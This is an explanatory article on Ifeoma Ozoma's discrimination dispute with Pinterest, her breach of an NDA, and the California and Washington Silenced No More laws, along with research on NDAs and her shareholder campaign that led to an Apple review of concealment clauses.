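# Ifeoma Ozoma on tech whistleblowing, NDAs and the Silenced No More Act

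## Ozoma's career and the dispute with Pinterest

Ifeoma Ozoma is an American public policy specialist who campaigns against secrecy clauses in employment contracts. She worked for Google, Facebook and then the image-sharing site Pinterest. She left Pinterest in May 2020, and in June she broke a non-disclosure agreement to say publicly that the company had discriminated against her as a Black woman. Pinterest denied treating her unfairly, then apologised for parts of its culture, and did not sue her. Ozoma later co-sponsored a California law, the Silenced No More Act, that limits what employers can require workers to keep secret. She has also used shareholder pressure to change contracts at other large tech companies.

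### The contracts involved

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a clause in one, that forbids a person to reveal specified information. Few people object to the basic idea. In Michigan Public's *It Really Is A Gag Order* (2021), Connie Leyva, the state senator behind the California bill, gave the innocent example of Coca-Cola stopping its staff from giving away Coke's secret ingredient. A non-disparagement clause goes further, because it is a promise not to criticise a company even when the criticism is true or rests on public facts. A former employee who has signed one could break it by posting that the firm promotes few women and linking to the firm's own diversity report.

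These promises are often part of a larger agreement. A settlement agreement ends a legal claim, usually in return for money. For example, a worker might withdraw a discrimination complaint and receive $40,000. A separation agreement is a contract that a person signs on leaving a job, often in return for severance pay, whether or not there is a legal claim. An engineer who is laid off might get three months' salary for signing one. Either agreement can make the payment depend on a promise of silence, so a person who needs the money has to decide about both at once.

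### Policy work at Google, Facebook and Pinterest

Ozoma interned at Google for two summers and joined its public policy department in 2015, according to *Pinterest and the Subtle Poison of Sexism and Racism in Silicon Valley*, TIME's March 2021 account of how three women left Pinterest. At Facebook she worked on hate speech and the rules for what users may post. At a company-wide meeting there, she asked Mark Zuckerberg why he had told employees nothing about the white supremacists who marched in Charlottesville in 2017. Zuckerberg praised her for asking and admitted that he should have spoken sooner, and TIME reports that nobody retaliated.

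In July 2018 she became the second member of Pinterest's new public policy and social impact team. She believes she got off on the wrong foot at her first meeting, by questioning the decision to leave InfoWars, Alex Jones's conspiracy outlet, on the site. The strategy as she remembers it was "Lay low. Don't weigh in on anything." (Pinterest did remove InfoWars that August, shortly after the news site Mashable asked about it.)

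Ozoma became known for her work on vaccine misinformation. Pinterest had banned anti-vaccination advice in 2017, before she arrived, but searches for "vaccine" still turned up a lot of it, so in 2018 the company stopped showing results for such searches. Ozoma defended this decision on national radio in February 2019, in Connecticut Public's *How Pinterest Jumped Into The Fight Against Health Misinformation* (2019). The interviewer raised an objection from Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the process was essentially secretive and offered no real appeal. Ozoma replied that the rules were public, that the search page explained why results were missing, and that users could appeal when Pinterest took something down. She pointed to the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Academy of Pediatrics as the authorities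 on what counts as harmful. That August, Pinterest began showing results for these searches again, but only from leading public health institutions and without comments or advertisements. Ozoma signed the announcement.

In December 2019, the campaign group Color of Change wrote to several wedding sites, asking them to stop promoting former slave plantations as venues. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wedding sites reconsider promoting former plantations as venues* reported that Pinterest users could still search for the venues but would see a warning, and that the site would limit its search suggestions and the spread of content promoting them. Another site, Zola, went further and delisted plantations altogether. Pinterest publicly thanked Color of Change, while Ozoma has said that she got the platform to act. Both may well be right, since someone inside a company still has to turn an outside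 request into policy.

Her manager's assessment of this work later became one of her best-known complaints. In WQCS's *Pinterest Sounds A More Contrite Tone After Black Former Employees Speak Out* (2020), Ozoma said that a written performance review had marked her down for not also presenting the arguments for promoting plantations, and that the review affected her pay.

### Pay, job level and the leak

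Pinterest assigns each employee a level, which largely determines salary and stock. Ozoma was at Level 4, but when she saw the company's chart of levels, she concluded that her job description belonged at Level 6. TIME put the difference at about $64,000 a year in salary and 33,675 shares, which Ozoma estimated could have been worth close to $2.5 million over four years. Her estimate implies a price of about $74 a share. TIME was writing just after the stock had hit a record high, so the shares would have been worth much less when she was making her claim.

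Pinterest answered that Ozoma lacked the experience for a higher level. According to TIME, the documents describing the levels set no minimum number of years, which weakens that answer but doesn't show that Level 6 was right. Ozoma argued the point with her manager, his manager and human resources for five months, then hired a lawyer, Peter Rukin. Aerica Shimizu Banks, who came from Google in May 2019 to run Pinterest's Washington office, found she was at Level 5 when she had expected Level 6, and also hired Rukin.

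Ozoma's first review had said that she "always exceeded expectations". She says that once she persisted about pay, her manager turned on her and began to criticise her "tone". Her account has some support from Janett Riebe, Pinterest's safety policy manager at the time, who told TIME that things "got nasty" and that colleagues started to leave Ozoma out of discussions. Pinterest investigated the two women's complaints more than once and dismissed them each time.

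A colleague, a white male engineer, then leaked Ozoma's personal details. He passed internal material to Project Veritas, a right-wing activist group, and her phone number, photograph and email address spread across YouTube, Reddit, 4chan and 8chan. She received rape and death threats. Banks says she had warned senior staff in her first month that Project Veritas might expose employees, and they told her not to reply to the email chain again. Ozoma says she texted screenshots of the threats to the chief executive, Ben Silbermann, and that the company did not help her get the material taken down, but friends at other tech firms did. By Ozoma's own account in WQCS, Pinterest fired the engineer about a week later, so her grievance was more about how the company protected her than about how it disciplined him.

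While the pay dispute was still open, Rukin filed complaints for both women with the California Department of Fair Employment and Housing, the state's workplace civil rights agency. Sources disagree about the dates, with TIME's chronology pointing to late 2019. In the *Order re Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement in Shareholder Derivative Suit* (2022), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised a later shareholder complaint, giving July 2019 for Ozoma and January 2020 for Banks and calling the filings lawsuits. The same summary wrongly describes Ozoma as Japanese American (Banks is) and another Pinterest executive as Black, so it is probably the less reliable source on details.

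Both complaints ended in mediation, with no finding on whether Pinterest had underpaid Ozoma and Banks or retaliated against them. The two women negotiated their departures in May 2020, and their severance packages included NDAs.

### June 2020

On June 2, a week after the murder of George Floyd, Pinterest published a statement in support of Black Lives Matter. Silbermann promised to make clear "that our Black employees matter". Ozoma has described this as her breaking point, and on June 15 she and Banks each posted a long thread on Twitter. They had written the posts in advance, chosen the hour and warned reporters they knew, much as they would have done for a policy launch.

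Ozoma's thread and the interviews around it describe the pay dispute, the plantation review and the leak, but Banks had further complaints. The Hill's *2 black women allege racial discrimination at Pinterest after leaving company* (2020) reported that she accused human resources of misrepresenting her pay and of having "pitted her" against Ozoma. She also said she lost responsibilities after taking up the treatment of contract workers. Pinterest had cut holiday pay for its lowest-paid contractors, in food service, cleaning and security, and Banks drafted the case for restoring it. The company restored the pay, and the general counsel then opened an investigation into whether Banks had lied about having outside lobbyists' support. Pinterest disputes her account of that exchange. Bloomberg's *Pinterest Policy Officials Leave, Alleging Discrimination*, which reported that two of the policy team's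 three members had left, quoted Banks as writing that her manager had made "disparaging comments about my ethnicity in front of my team".

Pinterest first replied that it had investigated thoroughly and was confident it had treated both women fairly. Its tone changed within about a week. Silbermann wrote to employees that "parts of our culture are broken" and that he was "truly sorry for letting you down", and a spokesman said the company never wanted anyone to feel as Ozoma and Banks had felt. Neither conceded anything about pay, level or retaliation. Nine months later, a spokesperson still told TIME that the company had looked into both women's levels and found them appropriate.

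The NDA barred Ozoma from discussing nearly everything that happened inside Pinterest, including discrimination, according to Michigan Public. She complained that such agreements are so broad that "you can't even speak to your spouse about what happened". She took a lawyer's advice before posting, but she still risked a lawsuit because California law at the time protected people who broke an NDA to talk about sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but not those who talked about race. "If Pinterest decided to sue me, I would be bankrupted," she said.

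Pinterest never sued Ozoma. It has not explained why, but the obvious guess is that it feared bad publicity, since it had just declared its solidarity with Black employees and would have been suing one for describing her treatment. TIME also reviewed an internal document that based Pinterest's response to a media crisis largely on how much damage executives expected to the share price. The risk of bad publicity would not protect a less visible employee. Ozoma had a lawyer, thorough documentation and many press contacts, and she chose to speak during a week of national debate about racism.

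### The Brougher settlement and the shareholder lawsuit

Ozoma left with six months' severance pay, but she lost her unvested stock and paid to continue her health insurance. Banks has not disclosed her terms. After the Twitter threads, neither woman received any more money from Pinterest.

Françoise Brougher, Pinterest's chief operating officer and most senior woman, got a much better outcome. Pinterest fired her over a video call in April 2020, and she refused to sign an NDA or endorse an announcement that she had resigned. In August she sued, alleging that Pinterest had paid her less than male peers, kept her out of important meetings and dismissed her for complaining. Three days later, employees walked out in support of all three women. The company settled in December for $22.5 million, which TIME called the largest known settlement for gender discrimination in US history. Law Street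 Media's *Pinterest Settles Former COO's Gender Discrimination Suit for $22.5M* reported from a securities filing that $20 million went to Brougher and her lawyers and $2.5 million to advancing women and underrepresented groups in tech. A spokesperson told The Hill for *Pinterest settling former executive's gender discrimination lawsuit for $22.5M* that Pinterest did not have to admit liability. The settlement contained no NDA.

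Ozoma and Banks called the outcome a slap in the face. Ozoma later made clear that she meant Pinterest, not Brougher, and that she was hurt that two Black women had taken the first risk and then dropped out of the story. The sums are hard to compare. Brougher's pay in 2019 was $21.7 million, mostly in stock that she lost when Pinterest fired her, so her settlement was worth roughly a year of her old pay before legal fees and taxes, compared with half a year for Ozoma. The gap is therefore much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Brougher also settled after filing a lawsuit and after six months of bad press, while Ozoma had signed before any of this happened.

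In November 2020, shareholders including the pension fund for Rhode Island's public employees sued Pinterest's directors and top executives, alleging that they had ignored discrimination. It was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so anything they won would go to the company. Ozoma and Banks were not parties, although Alsup wrote that the case arose in large part from them.

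The settlement committed Pinterest to $50 million for diversity and inclusion over up to ten years. Alsup, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave the deal preliminary approval with visible reluctance. He noted that it didn't require Pinterest to spend any of the $50 million, and called that part "a weak therapeutic". He viewed the other terms more favorably. They included regular pay audits by race and sex, employee access to pay information for their own job family, and help for employees whose personal details are published.

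Pinterest also promised not to enforce existing NDAs against people who had made claims of race or sex discrimination, provided they spoke only about the underlying events and how they had reported them. As worded, the promise covers Ozoma, who had spoken out about seventeen months earlier without that protection. But the deal did not require Pinterest to tell people who had signed NDAs about the promise, and Alsup said this might cancel the benefit, because those who had not heard of it would still fear a lawsuit. He urged the parties to reconsider but did not insist. Separately, Pinterest gave the court a sworn statement that it had stopped requiring NDAs in harassment and discrimination suits.

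The parties settled while the motion to dismiss was still pending, so the court never ruled on whether the allegations were true. Alsup thought the plaintiffs' legal case was relatively weak because they had to show that directors had knowingly ignored misconduct. He also noted that a special committee of Pinterest's board had interviewed about 350 current and former employees and made recommendations before most of the lawyers' work began, though he found most of those recommendations "general, nonbinding, and timid".

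Alsup gave the settlement final approval on June 9, 2022, according to Cohen Milstein's *In re Pinterest Derivative Litigation*, the lead law firm's summary of the case. The lawyers had asked for nearly $5.4 million in fees. He gave them $2.5 million and held back the rest until he could see "how much benefit really flows from the settlement", as Bloomberg Law's *Pinterest Shareholder Attorneys' Fees Cut in Half in Bias Case* (2022) reported. In November 2024 he awarded another $2.5 million and said he was "satisfied" with both sides' efforts, according to Law360's *In re Pinterest Derivative Litigation*. He had doubted that Pinterest would spend the money, so his satisfaction is decent evidence that the company took its obligations seriously, but it doesn't show whether Black employees there are now better paid or treated.

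### Earthseed, the Kapor Center and "My NDA"

After Pinterest, Ozoma founded Earthseed, a consulting firm for public policy and tech accountability, and Banks started a diversity consultancy called Shiso. TIME credited Ozoma, Banks and Rukin with helping to draft the bill that became the Silenced No More Act. Ozoma had the larger public role. Earthseed co-sponsored the bill, and she raised $108,000 for the campaign and was due to give the main testimony at the bill's first hearing, while Banks sent Leyva a letter of support. Ozoma also launched the Tech Worker Handbook, a free online guide for people thinking of speaking out.

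Ozoma is now Director of Technology Policy for Kapor Center Advocacy, where she works on tech industry accountability and legislation, according to her Kapor Center staff profile, *Ifeoma Ozoma*. Juliane Dressner and Miriam Shor's documentary *My NDA*, which played at South by Southwest in March 2026, follows Ozoma and two other people who set out to expose how employers use NDAs.

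## The Silenced No More laws in California and Washington

Ozoma's main argument for limiting NDAs is that secrecy about unlawful treatment protects repeat offenders. A worker who takes a settlement and stays quiet can't warn the next worker, and two people with the same abusive manager may never find out about each other. Her firm, Earthseed, made this argument to California's legislators in a joint letter with two other groups. The letter appears in *SB 331 (Leyva)* (2021), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill that became the Silenced No More Act. The groups wrote that secret settlements perpetuate racial discrimination as much as they do sexual harassment, because "those who raise the complaints are effectively silenced".

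The staff's example was Larry Nassar, the USA Gymnastics team doctor, who sexually abused more than 200 people. One of them, the Olympic champion McKayla Maroney, reportedly faced a $100,000 penalty under her settlement agreement if she talked about the abuse. She spoke anyway, and USA Gymnastics said it would not seek the money.

### The gap in California's 2018 laws

California had already accepted this argument for sex-based claims. In 2018 Senator Connie Leyva wrote SB 820, which banned settlement terms that hid the facts of sexual assault, sexual harassment or sex discrimination. It applied to agreements made from January 2019 onwards, and only if the victim had already filed a claim in court or with a government agency. A companion law, SB 1300, stopped employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts in return for a job, a raise or a bonus. It didn't cover separation agreements,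 because employees sign those as part of leaving a job.

SB 820 covered Ozoma's complaints about sex discrimination but not those about race. She wrote in a New York Times op-ed that "only one part of my identity was protected", a line the law firm Constantine Cannon quoted when nominating her in its *2021 Whistleblower of the Year Candidate*. In practice, the two parts are hard to separate. If a company paid a Black woman less than a white man in the same job, she could safely say that her sex was the reason, but the company could sue her for saying that her race was. The committee's staff saw "no obvious rationale" for this distinction. Business groups that opposed the new bill didn't offer one either in the objections the committee recorded, which were mostly about severance pay and lawsuits.

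Leyva introduced SB 331 in February 2021. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill, were Earthseed, the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. Ozoma was therefore one of several people behind the Act, although Leyva and the sponsors used her case to explain why California needed it. The Assembly passed the bill 58 to 13 and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB331* (2021). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 7.

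In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*, Ozoma complained that most of the prominent tech accountability groups she had asked to support the bill "were not interested". Nearly forty organisations had backed it by April 2021, but most were unions, lawyers' associations and civil rights groups.

### What SB 331 changed

The California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), the enacted text of SB 331, has separate rules for settlement agreements and for the contracts people sign when they start, keep or leave a job.

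For settlement agreements, the Act extends the 2018 ban to workplace harassment, discrimination and retaliation on every ground in the state's civil rights law, including race, religion, age and disability. As under SB 820, the ban applies only if the worker has already filed a claim in court or with an agency, so a settlement reached after only a lawyer's letter can still include an NDA. The Act also bans clauses that restrict disclosure without preventing it. The committee's staff explained this change with the example of a lawyer who allows a worker to talk only at midnight on the summit of Mount Everest, then argues that the clause doesn't "prevent" disclosure.

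The rules for employment and separation agreements cover many more kinds of conduct. An employer can't use either agreement to stop someone from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include anything the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. By the committee's reasoning, a restaurant could bar its staff from criticising its bland burgers, but not from revealing that the meat was spoiled. The protection doesn't cover dangers that break no law, which matters for AI safety concerns.

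Any clause in these contracts that limits what an employee may say about working conditions must come with a warning, in substantially the Act's own words: "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts". It also names harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the worker has reason to believe is unlawful. This warning is probably one of the most useful parts of the Act, because employees see the exception before they sign. As the committee's staff pointed out, a clause that no court would enforce can still frighten people into silence, and few employees will look up the statute.

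An employer offering a separation agreement must also tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The employee may sign sooner, but the employer can't induce this by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to people who sign early.

Either kind of agreement can still keep the amount paid secret. A settlement agreement can also conceal the claimant's identity, and any facts that would reveal it, if the claimant asks and no government agency or official is a party. Employers can protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts, and they can make a departing worker give up the right to sue.

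The two sets of rules also appear to leave a gap, because a worker who complains of discrimination only to human resources and accepts a negotiated settlement could still end up under an NDA about it. The rules for separation agreements don't apply to a negotiated settlement of a discrimination claim the employee has filed, even if only through the company's internal complaint process. To count as negotiated, the settlement must be voluntary and informed, give the employee something of value and allow a chance to hire a lawyer. The ban on secrecy in settlement agreements applies only to claims filed in court or with an agency.

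### Ozoma's agreement under the old and new rules

Ozoma signed her NDA after filing a complaint with California's civil rights agency, so SB 820 protected what she said about sex discrimination but not racial discrimination. SB 1300 did not protect her because she was leaving her job.

If Ozoma had signed the same agreement in May 2022, her complaint to the agency would have triggered the wider ban, and the NDA could not have stopped her from describing the facts of either claim. The separate rules for people leaving a job might not have applied, because she had a lawyer and a filed claim, although she could have disputed that the deal was voluntary. She told dot.LA that signing "was my only option for retaining health insurance and compensation" at the start of the pandemic. Pinterest could still have stopped her from revealing how much it paid her or criticising lawful business decisions,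 such as leaving InfoWars on the site.

The result might have been very different if she had complained only to human resources, as she did for months before hiring a lawyer. Her protection would then have depended on whether the deal counted as a negotiated settlement.

The Act does not cover the agreement Ozoma signed. Its extension to race and other grounds applies only to settlement agreements made on or after January 1, 2022, and its rules for separation agreements have no provision covering older ones. She has to rely on Pinterest's later promise, in the shareholder settlement, not to enforce such NDAs. People with older agreements about race were no freer to speak than before, so Ozoma overstated the Act's reach when she tweeted, after Newsom signed the bill, that "40 MILLION people no longer have to stay silent". That figure is roughly the whole population of California.

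### Washington's version

Two other former tech workers led the campaign in Washington. Cher Scarlett, a software engineer who had helped lead the #AppleToo movement at Apple, contacted state senator Karen Keiser in October 2021, as Love (2021) reported for Reuters. Chelsey Glasson, who had sued Google for pregnancy discrimination, also wrote to Keiser. Representative Liz Berry introduced HB 1795, the bill that passed, and worked closely with both women to draft it, according to the Washington State House Democrats' *WA House Passes Silenced No More Act*.

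Both also testified. Glasson said that Google had presented her with a "walk-away" agreement, including an NDA, six days after her daughter was born. GeekWire's *Silenced No More bill targeting NDAs used by tech companies passes* reported that Scarlett said workers sign away their voice because they need money to last until their next job.

Ozoma's clearest contribution in Washington was the example she had set. The Silenced No More Foundation (2022), a support network for whistleblowers, said that California's Act had inspired the Washington bills and that the Act drew on what had happened to Ozoma and Banks at Pinterest. Ozoma may have helped privately, but neither the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1795* (2022) nor the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1795* (2022) lists her as a witness.

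Washington had barred employers from requiring NDAs about sexual harassment and assault as a condition of employment, but the ban exempted confidential settlements. HB 1795 replaced it with a much stronger law, codified as *RCW 49.44.211*. Under the new law, an agreement can't stop a worker from discussing conduct that the worker reasonably believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment or retaliation, a wage and hour violation, or sexual assault. The law also covers conduct that goes against "a clear mandate of public policy". It protects independent contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It applies to settlements whether or not anyone has filed a claim, so unlike California's law, it covers settlements of internal complaints.

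Washington's penalties are also firmer than California's. An employer breaks the law just by asking someone to agree to a banned clause or threatening to enforce one. The worker can then sue for actual damages or $10,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees. California's SB 331 contains no fixed sum. Washington's law also applies to any NDA signed by a state resident, so an employer can't avoid it by specifying another state's law in the contract.

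Washington's law took effect on June 9, 2022, and applies to older contracts than California's does. It voids banned clauses that workers agreed to when hired or during employment, however old the contract, but a worker can recover damages over an old clause only if the employer tries to enforce it. It doesn't affect older agreements that settled legal claims, so it wouldn't have freed someone in Ozoma's position either. The 2026 text of the state code, *Wash. Rev. Code § 49.44.211* on Counsel Stack, opens with the same ban.

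HB 1795 was more divisive than SB 331. It passed the House by 56 votes to 40 and the Senate by 29 to 20.

### Objections to the laws

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of thirteen business groups against SB 331. Its main prediction was that the bill would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements". No law requires severance pay, and employers offer it partly to protect their reputations. If they can no longer buy silence, they may pay less or nothing, which would hurt people who have just lost their jobs.

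The committee's staff conceded that a promise of silence has some value to an employer and that the bill would reduce it. But they thought the loss would be small, because most former employees have little money to recover and suing one is a public relations disaster. Pinterest's decision not to sue Ozoma fits this reasoning well. Employers would also keep the other things they pay for, mainly protection against lawsuits and leaks of trade secrets. The coalition had feared that the bill would take these away too, so Leyva amended it to say explicitly that it wouldn't.

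The coalition also warned that employers would wait for a formal claim before offering severance, since the bill allowed more secrecy after one. Waiting would make little sense if the worker had filed a discrimination claim in court or with an agency, because the employer still couldn't hide the facts. The objection is stronger when the worker has complained only inside the company.

Some victims want secrecy. The laws don't oblige anyone to speak, and California lets claimants keep their identities confidential, though Washington's law has no similar exception. In Washington, a victim can't make a binding promise of silence about the conduct covered, even in return for a larger payment. The same is generally true in California once the victim has filed a claim in court or with an agency, but a settlement reached before then can still include an NDA. These limits take away a choice that some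 victims would want. The best defence of them is that much of the harm from secrecy falls on other people. In *Hushing Contracts*, the legal scholars David Hoffman and Erik Lampmann argue that courts should generally refuse to enforce such agreements because they hide harms that can spread. The next employee to work for the same manager has no say in the settlement and no way of knowing that it exists. That reasoning is strong for a repeat offender, but much weaker for an isolated incident that the victim would rather forget.

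Business groups in Washington focused on the bill's vagueness. The Association of Washington Business and the Washington Retail Association testified against it in the Senate, where opponents said that an employee could reasonably but wrongly believe something was illegal, and that only a court could settle whether a given agreement was valid. California's legislators had faced a similar problem because their first draft protected talk about "potentially unlawful" acts, which could have meant almost anything. They switched to "reasonable cause to believe", a test already in the state's whistleblower law. People can still dispute what counts as reasonable cause, but a stricter test would make workers prove their case before they could safely talk about it.

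An employer that faces false accusations can also sue for defamation, as the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) pointed out. Truth is a defence to defamation, but not to breaking a non-disparagement clause.

### Evidence from employer reviews

The most direct evidence comes from three earlier state laws. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied California's SB 1300, which took effect in January 2019, and similar laws in New Jersey (March 2019) and Illinois (January 2020). All three limited the use of NDAs in employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct. (Hendrix called California the first state to ban NDAs that cover up harassment and discrimination, which overlooks the New Jersey and Illinois laws.)

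The three economists used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. They compared how reviews changed in the three states after the laws with how they changed in states that had passed no such law. They also checked whether reviews changed more in industries where NDAs are more common, as they should have if the laws were responsible. Around 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services have an NDA, compared with 41% in construction.

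The final version of the study came out in the journal PNAS in 2026, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives its main figures. Average ratings fell by about 6%, or a fifth of a star for a company with 3.5 stars, and most of the drop was at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The "Cons" section of reviews grew about 8% longer, while the "Pros" section stayed the same length.

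The economists think ratings fell because people became more willing to describe bad experiences, rather than because workplaces got worse. The 2022 version of their paper reports that reviewers also became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, as one would expect if they were less afraid of retaliation.

The study didn't test SB 820 or SB 331, so it provides little evidence about settlement or separation agreements. The effects are short-run, and the economists attributed 20–30% of the change in ratings and in hidden details to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. Glassdoor reviews are unverified, and a rise in complaints about harassment doesn't show that anyone stopped a harasser.

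*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies received more news coverage, and more negative coverage, after states weakened NDAs about misconduct. The increase was mostly among large, well-known employers, so staff at obscure companies may gain less from the right to speak. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster after states limited NDAs. This is the best sign so far that openness changes how companies behave, although safer workplaces don't necessarily have fewer repeat harassers.

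Together, these studies give good support to Ozoma's claim that NDAs suppress bad news about employers. They don't settle the argument over severance pay, because none of them measures what employers offer people who leave.

### Workers outside the covered states

Ozoma always wanted the Act to spread to other states. Her slides from the day after Leyva introduced the bill, included in Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021), list "building momentum for adoption nationwide" as a goal. When people told her later that year that they couldn't wait for their own state to act, she asked why they weren't contacting their lawmakers.

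Congress has done much less. According to Lift Our Voices' *Congress Passes Second Landmark #MeToo Bill This Year*, the Speak Out Act of 2022 covers only NDAs signed before a dispute begins, and only disputes about sexual harassment or assault. The act wouldn't have helped Ozoma, who signed her NDA at the end of a dispute about pay, race and sex.

In *Breaking the Code of Silence*, a January 2026 interview (Ozoma and De Angelis, 2026), Ozoma said that tech companies hire all over the country and the world, and that outside the covered states you are "totally left on your own". A few companies have voluntarily extended the protections to all their staff, but for everyone else, protection depends on where they live. She added that the federal agencies responsible for labor issues, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, are "much weaker" since the Trump administration fired many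 of their lawyers, and that a worker who files a federal complaint is now just as likely to see a ruling for the employer. She gave no figures for this. If she is right, workers in states with weak laws will be hurt most, because those in California and Washington can also turn to state law.

She also said she has "no doubt" that many of the people tech companies have laid off had spoken up at some point. This suspicion is hard to test, since a company can punish someone by including them in a mass layoff without giving a reason. Limits on NDAs can leave a worker free to speak under the contract, but they can't stop the worker from losing a salary and health insurance for doing so. Ozoma concluded that advocates should be "careful not to ask people to martyr themselves".

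## Shareholder pressure and the Tech Worker Handbook

While the Silenced No More Act was still going through California's legislature, Ozoma was looking for ways to help workers in other states without a new law. She set out to convince investors that secrecy clauses could cost them money, so that they would push companies to change their contracts everywhere. She also used the Tech Worker Handbook to help workers prepare before they spoke out.

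### The financial argument

Ozoma thinks companies respond more readily to financial risk than to appeals about racism or sexism. Pinterest's crisis planning, which focused on the share price, gave her some reason to believe this. In Ozoma and De Angelis's 2026 interview, De Angelis recalled Ozoma saying that her leverage had been money, because shareholders end up paying for lawsuits, and that she had taken the idea of pressing shareholders from the environmental movement.

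Investors had often voted down proposals on social issues. Ozoma explained that such proposals fail "because the case to shareholders isn't clear" (Hinchliffe, 2022, *Microsoft is the latest company to drop NDAs*). So she aimed her case at Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, asset managers with large stakes in most big American companies.

Ozoma organized shareholder pressure through the Transparency in Employment Agreements Coalition, which she co-founded in 2021. Floberg's *Pulling back the curtain on concealment clauses* lists the other members as Open MIC (a shareholder advocacy group where Floberg works), the consultancy Whistle Stop Capital and the Minderoo Foundation. The coalition chose companies by their size, the number of workers affected, known problems with their culture and how exposed their brands were. It then wrote a separate case for each company and found shareholders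 willing to file proposals.

The campaign opposed what it called "concealment clauses", which are NDAs, non-disparagement clauses and similar contract terms that can hide harassment, discrimination or other unlawful acts. The coalition also included arbitration agreements in this category, which require workers to take disputes to a private hearing instead of a court.

Nia Impact Capital's *Apple Exempt Solicitation*, a 2022 filing that urged Apple's shareholders to support the campaign, gives the fullest version of the financial case. Its best argument is that a manager whose department has a harassment problem would like to keep it quiet, while investors would want to know early. Nia cited the games company Activision Blizzard, which reportedly kept sexual misconduct complaints from its own board for years and then faced government lawsuits and employee walkouts. Nia also warned that hidden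 complaints can surface all at once when a law changes or one person breaks an NDA.

Other parts of the case were weaker. Nia told investors that Pinterest had suffered when workers broke their NDAs, and The Irish Times' *Apple to end employee gagging clauses after activist campaign* (2022) repeated that this "led to" a $23 million settlement and a $50 million diversity pledge. But the settlement went to Françoise Brougher, who had refused to sign an NDA, and the pledge didn't oblige Pinterest to spend the money. Even if both sums are counted, they total less than one day of Apple's 2021 profits. Nia also cited studies in which companies with more diverse staff earned higher returns, but these show only a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit widely.

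### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a request that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. An investor who has owned enough shares for long enough can send the company a short proposal. The company prints it, usually alongside the board's reasons for opposing it, in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. Votes are counted by share, so a few asset managers can decide the result. Governance Intelligence notes that the vote is usually not binding, even when a majority supports the proposal, but that companies often respond to a high vote.

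A company that wants to leave out a shareholder proposal can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, for a "no-action" letter. CFO explains that in such a letter the SEC says it would not recommend enforcement action if the company omitted the proposal. The company has to give a permitted reason, for instance that it has already done what the investor wants, or that the matter is ordinary business for managers to decide.

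### The Apple proposal

Nia, a California investment firm, filed its proposal at Apple in September 2021. Open MIC's *Shareholders tell Apple using employment agreements as gag orders to hide discrimination* described it as a request to add protective language to employment agreements. But in the actual text, Open MIC's *Apple Draft Resolution*, Nia only asks the board for a public report on the risks of using concealment clauses to hide harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts.

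On October 18, Apple asked the SEC for permission to omit the proposal. It argued there was nothing to report on, because its policy was not to use such clauses and it was "not aware" of any. Shortly afterwards, Cher Scarlett, who later campaigned for Washington's law, published the severance agreement Apple had asked her to sign. It included an NDA and a non-disparagement clause, with a penalty of $10,000 for each breach. Nia Impact Capital added that Apple had reportedly declined a former employee's request to include California's wording about unlawful acts in her settlement agreement.

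In December, the SEC's staff rejected Apple's attempt to keep Nia's proposal from a shareholder vote. They wrote that Apple's policies and practices "do not compare favorably with the guidelines of the Proposal", so the company had not already done what Nia wanted. The staff did not accuse Apple of misleading anyone, but treasurers from eight US states wanted to know whether it had. In a January letter to the SEC's chair, *Letter to Gensler about Apple and Transparency in Employment Agreements* (2022), they asked the agency to investigate what Apple had told it.

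Apple had a stronger case to make to its shareholders than its "not aware" claim suggests. Governance Intelligence's *Apple shareholders back social proposals* quotes the board's view that the company's Business Conduct Policy already protected the right to speak about "wages, hours or working conditions", and that working conditions include unlawful acts. Most people left Apple without a separation agreement, and Apple had promised to use California's wording throughout the United States for those who signed one. In 2018, Apple had also stopped requiring arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims, including for people who had signed older agreements.

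Nia's main reply was that a policy isn't a contract. A worker who has just signed an agreement with a $10,000 penalty could reasonably think it overrides a general policy on the company's website. Nia also pointed out that Apple's promise covered only the United States and that Apple hadn't explained how it checked the contracts of people who work for it through outside firms.

On March 4, 2022, the proposal won 50.04% of the votes cast, though Nia's side later gave the figure as 50.4%. A proposal for a civil rights audit, which drew heavily on the racial justice movement, got 54% at the same meeting. The proposal with the more explicit moral appeal did slightly better, which fits poorly with Ozoma's theory. The two asked for different things, so the comparison can't show which argument moved investors, but it gives little reason to think a financial case was necessary.

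### What Apple's review found

According to the report Apple published in December 2022, *Our Commitment to an Open and Collaborative Workplace*, outside lawyers reviewed the company's policies and documents in places with about 96% of its staff worldwide. They confirmed that Apple's global policy was to let people speak about harassment, discrimination and anything they believed unlawful. They also found "limited instances" of terms that a reasonable person would read as restricting this. Apple promised not to enforce those terms and to make "improvements and clarifications going forward", and it judged the risks to the company to be low.

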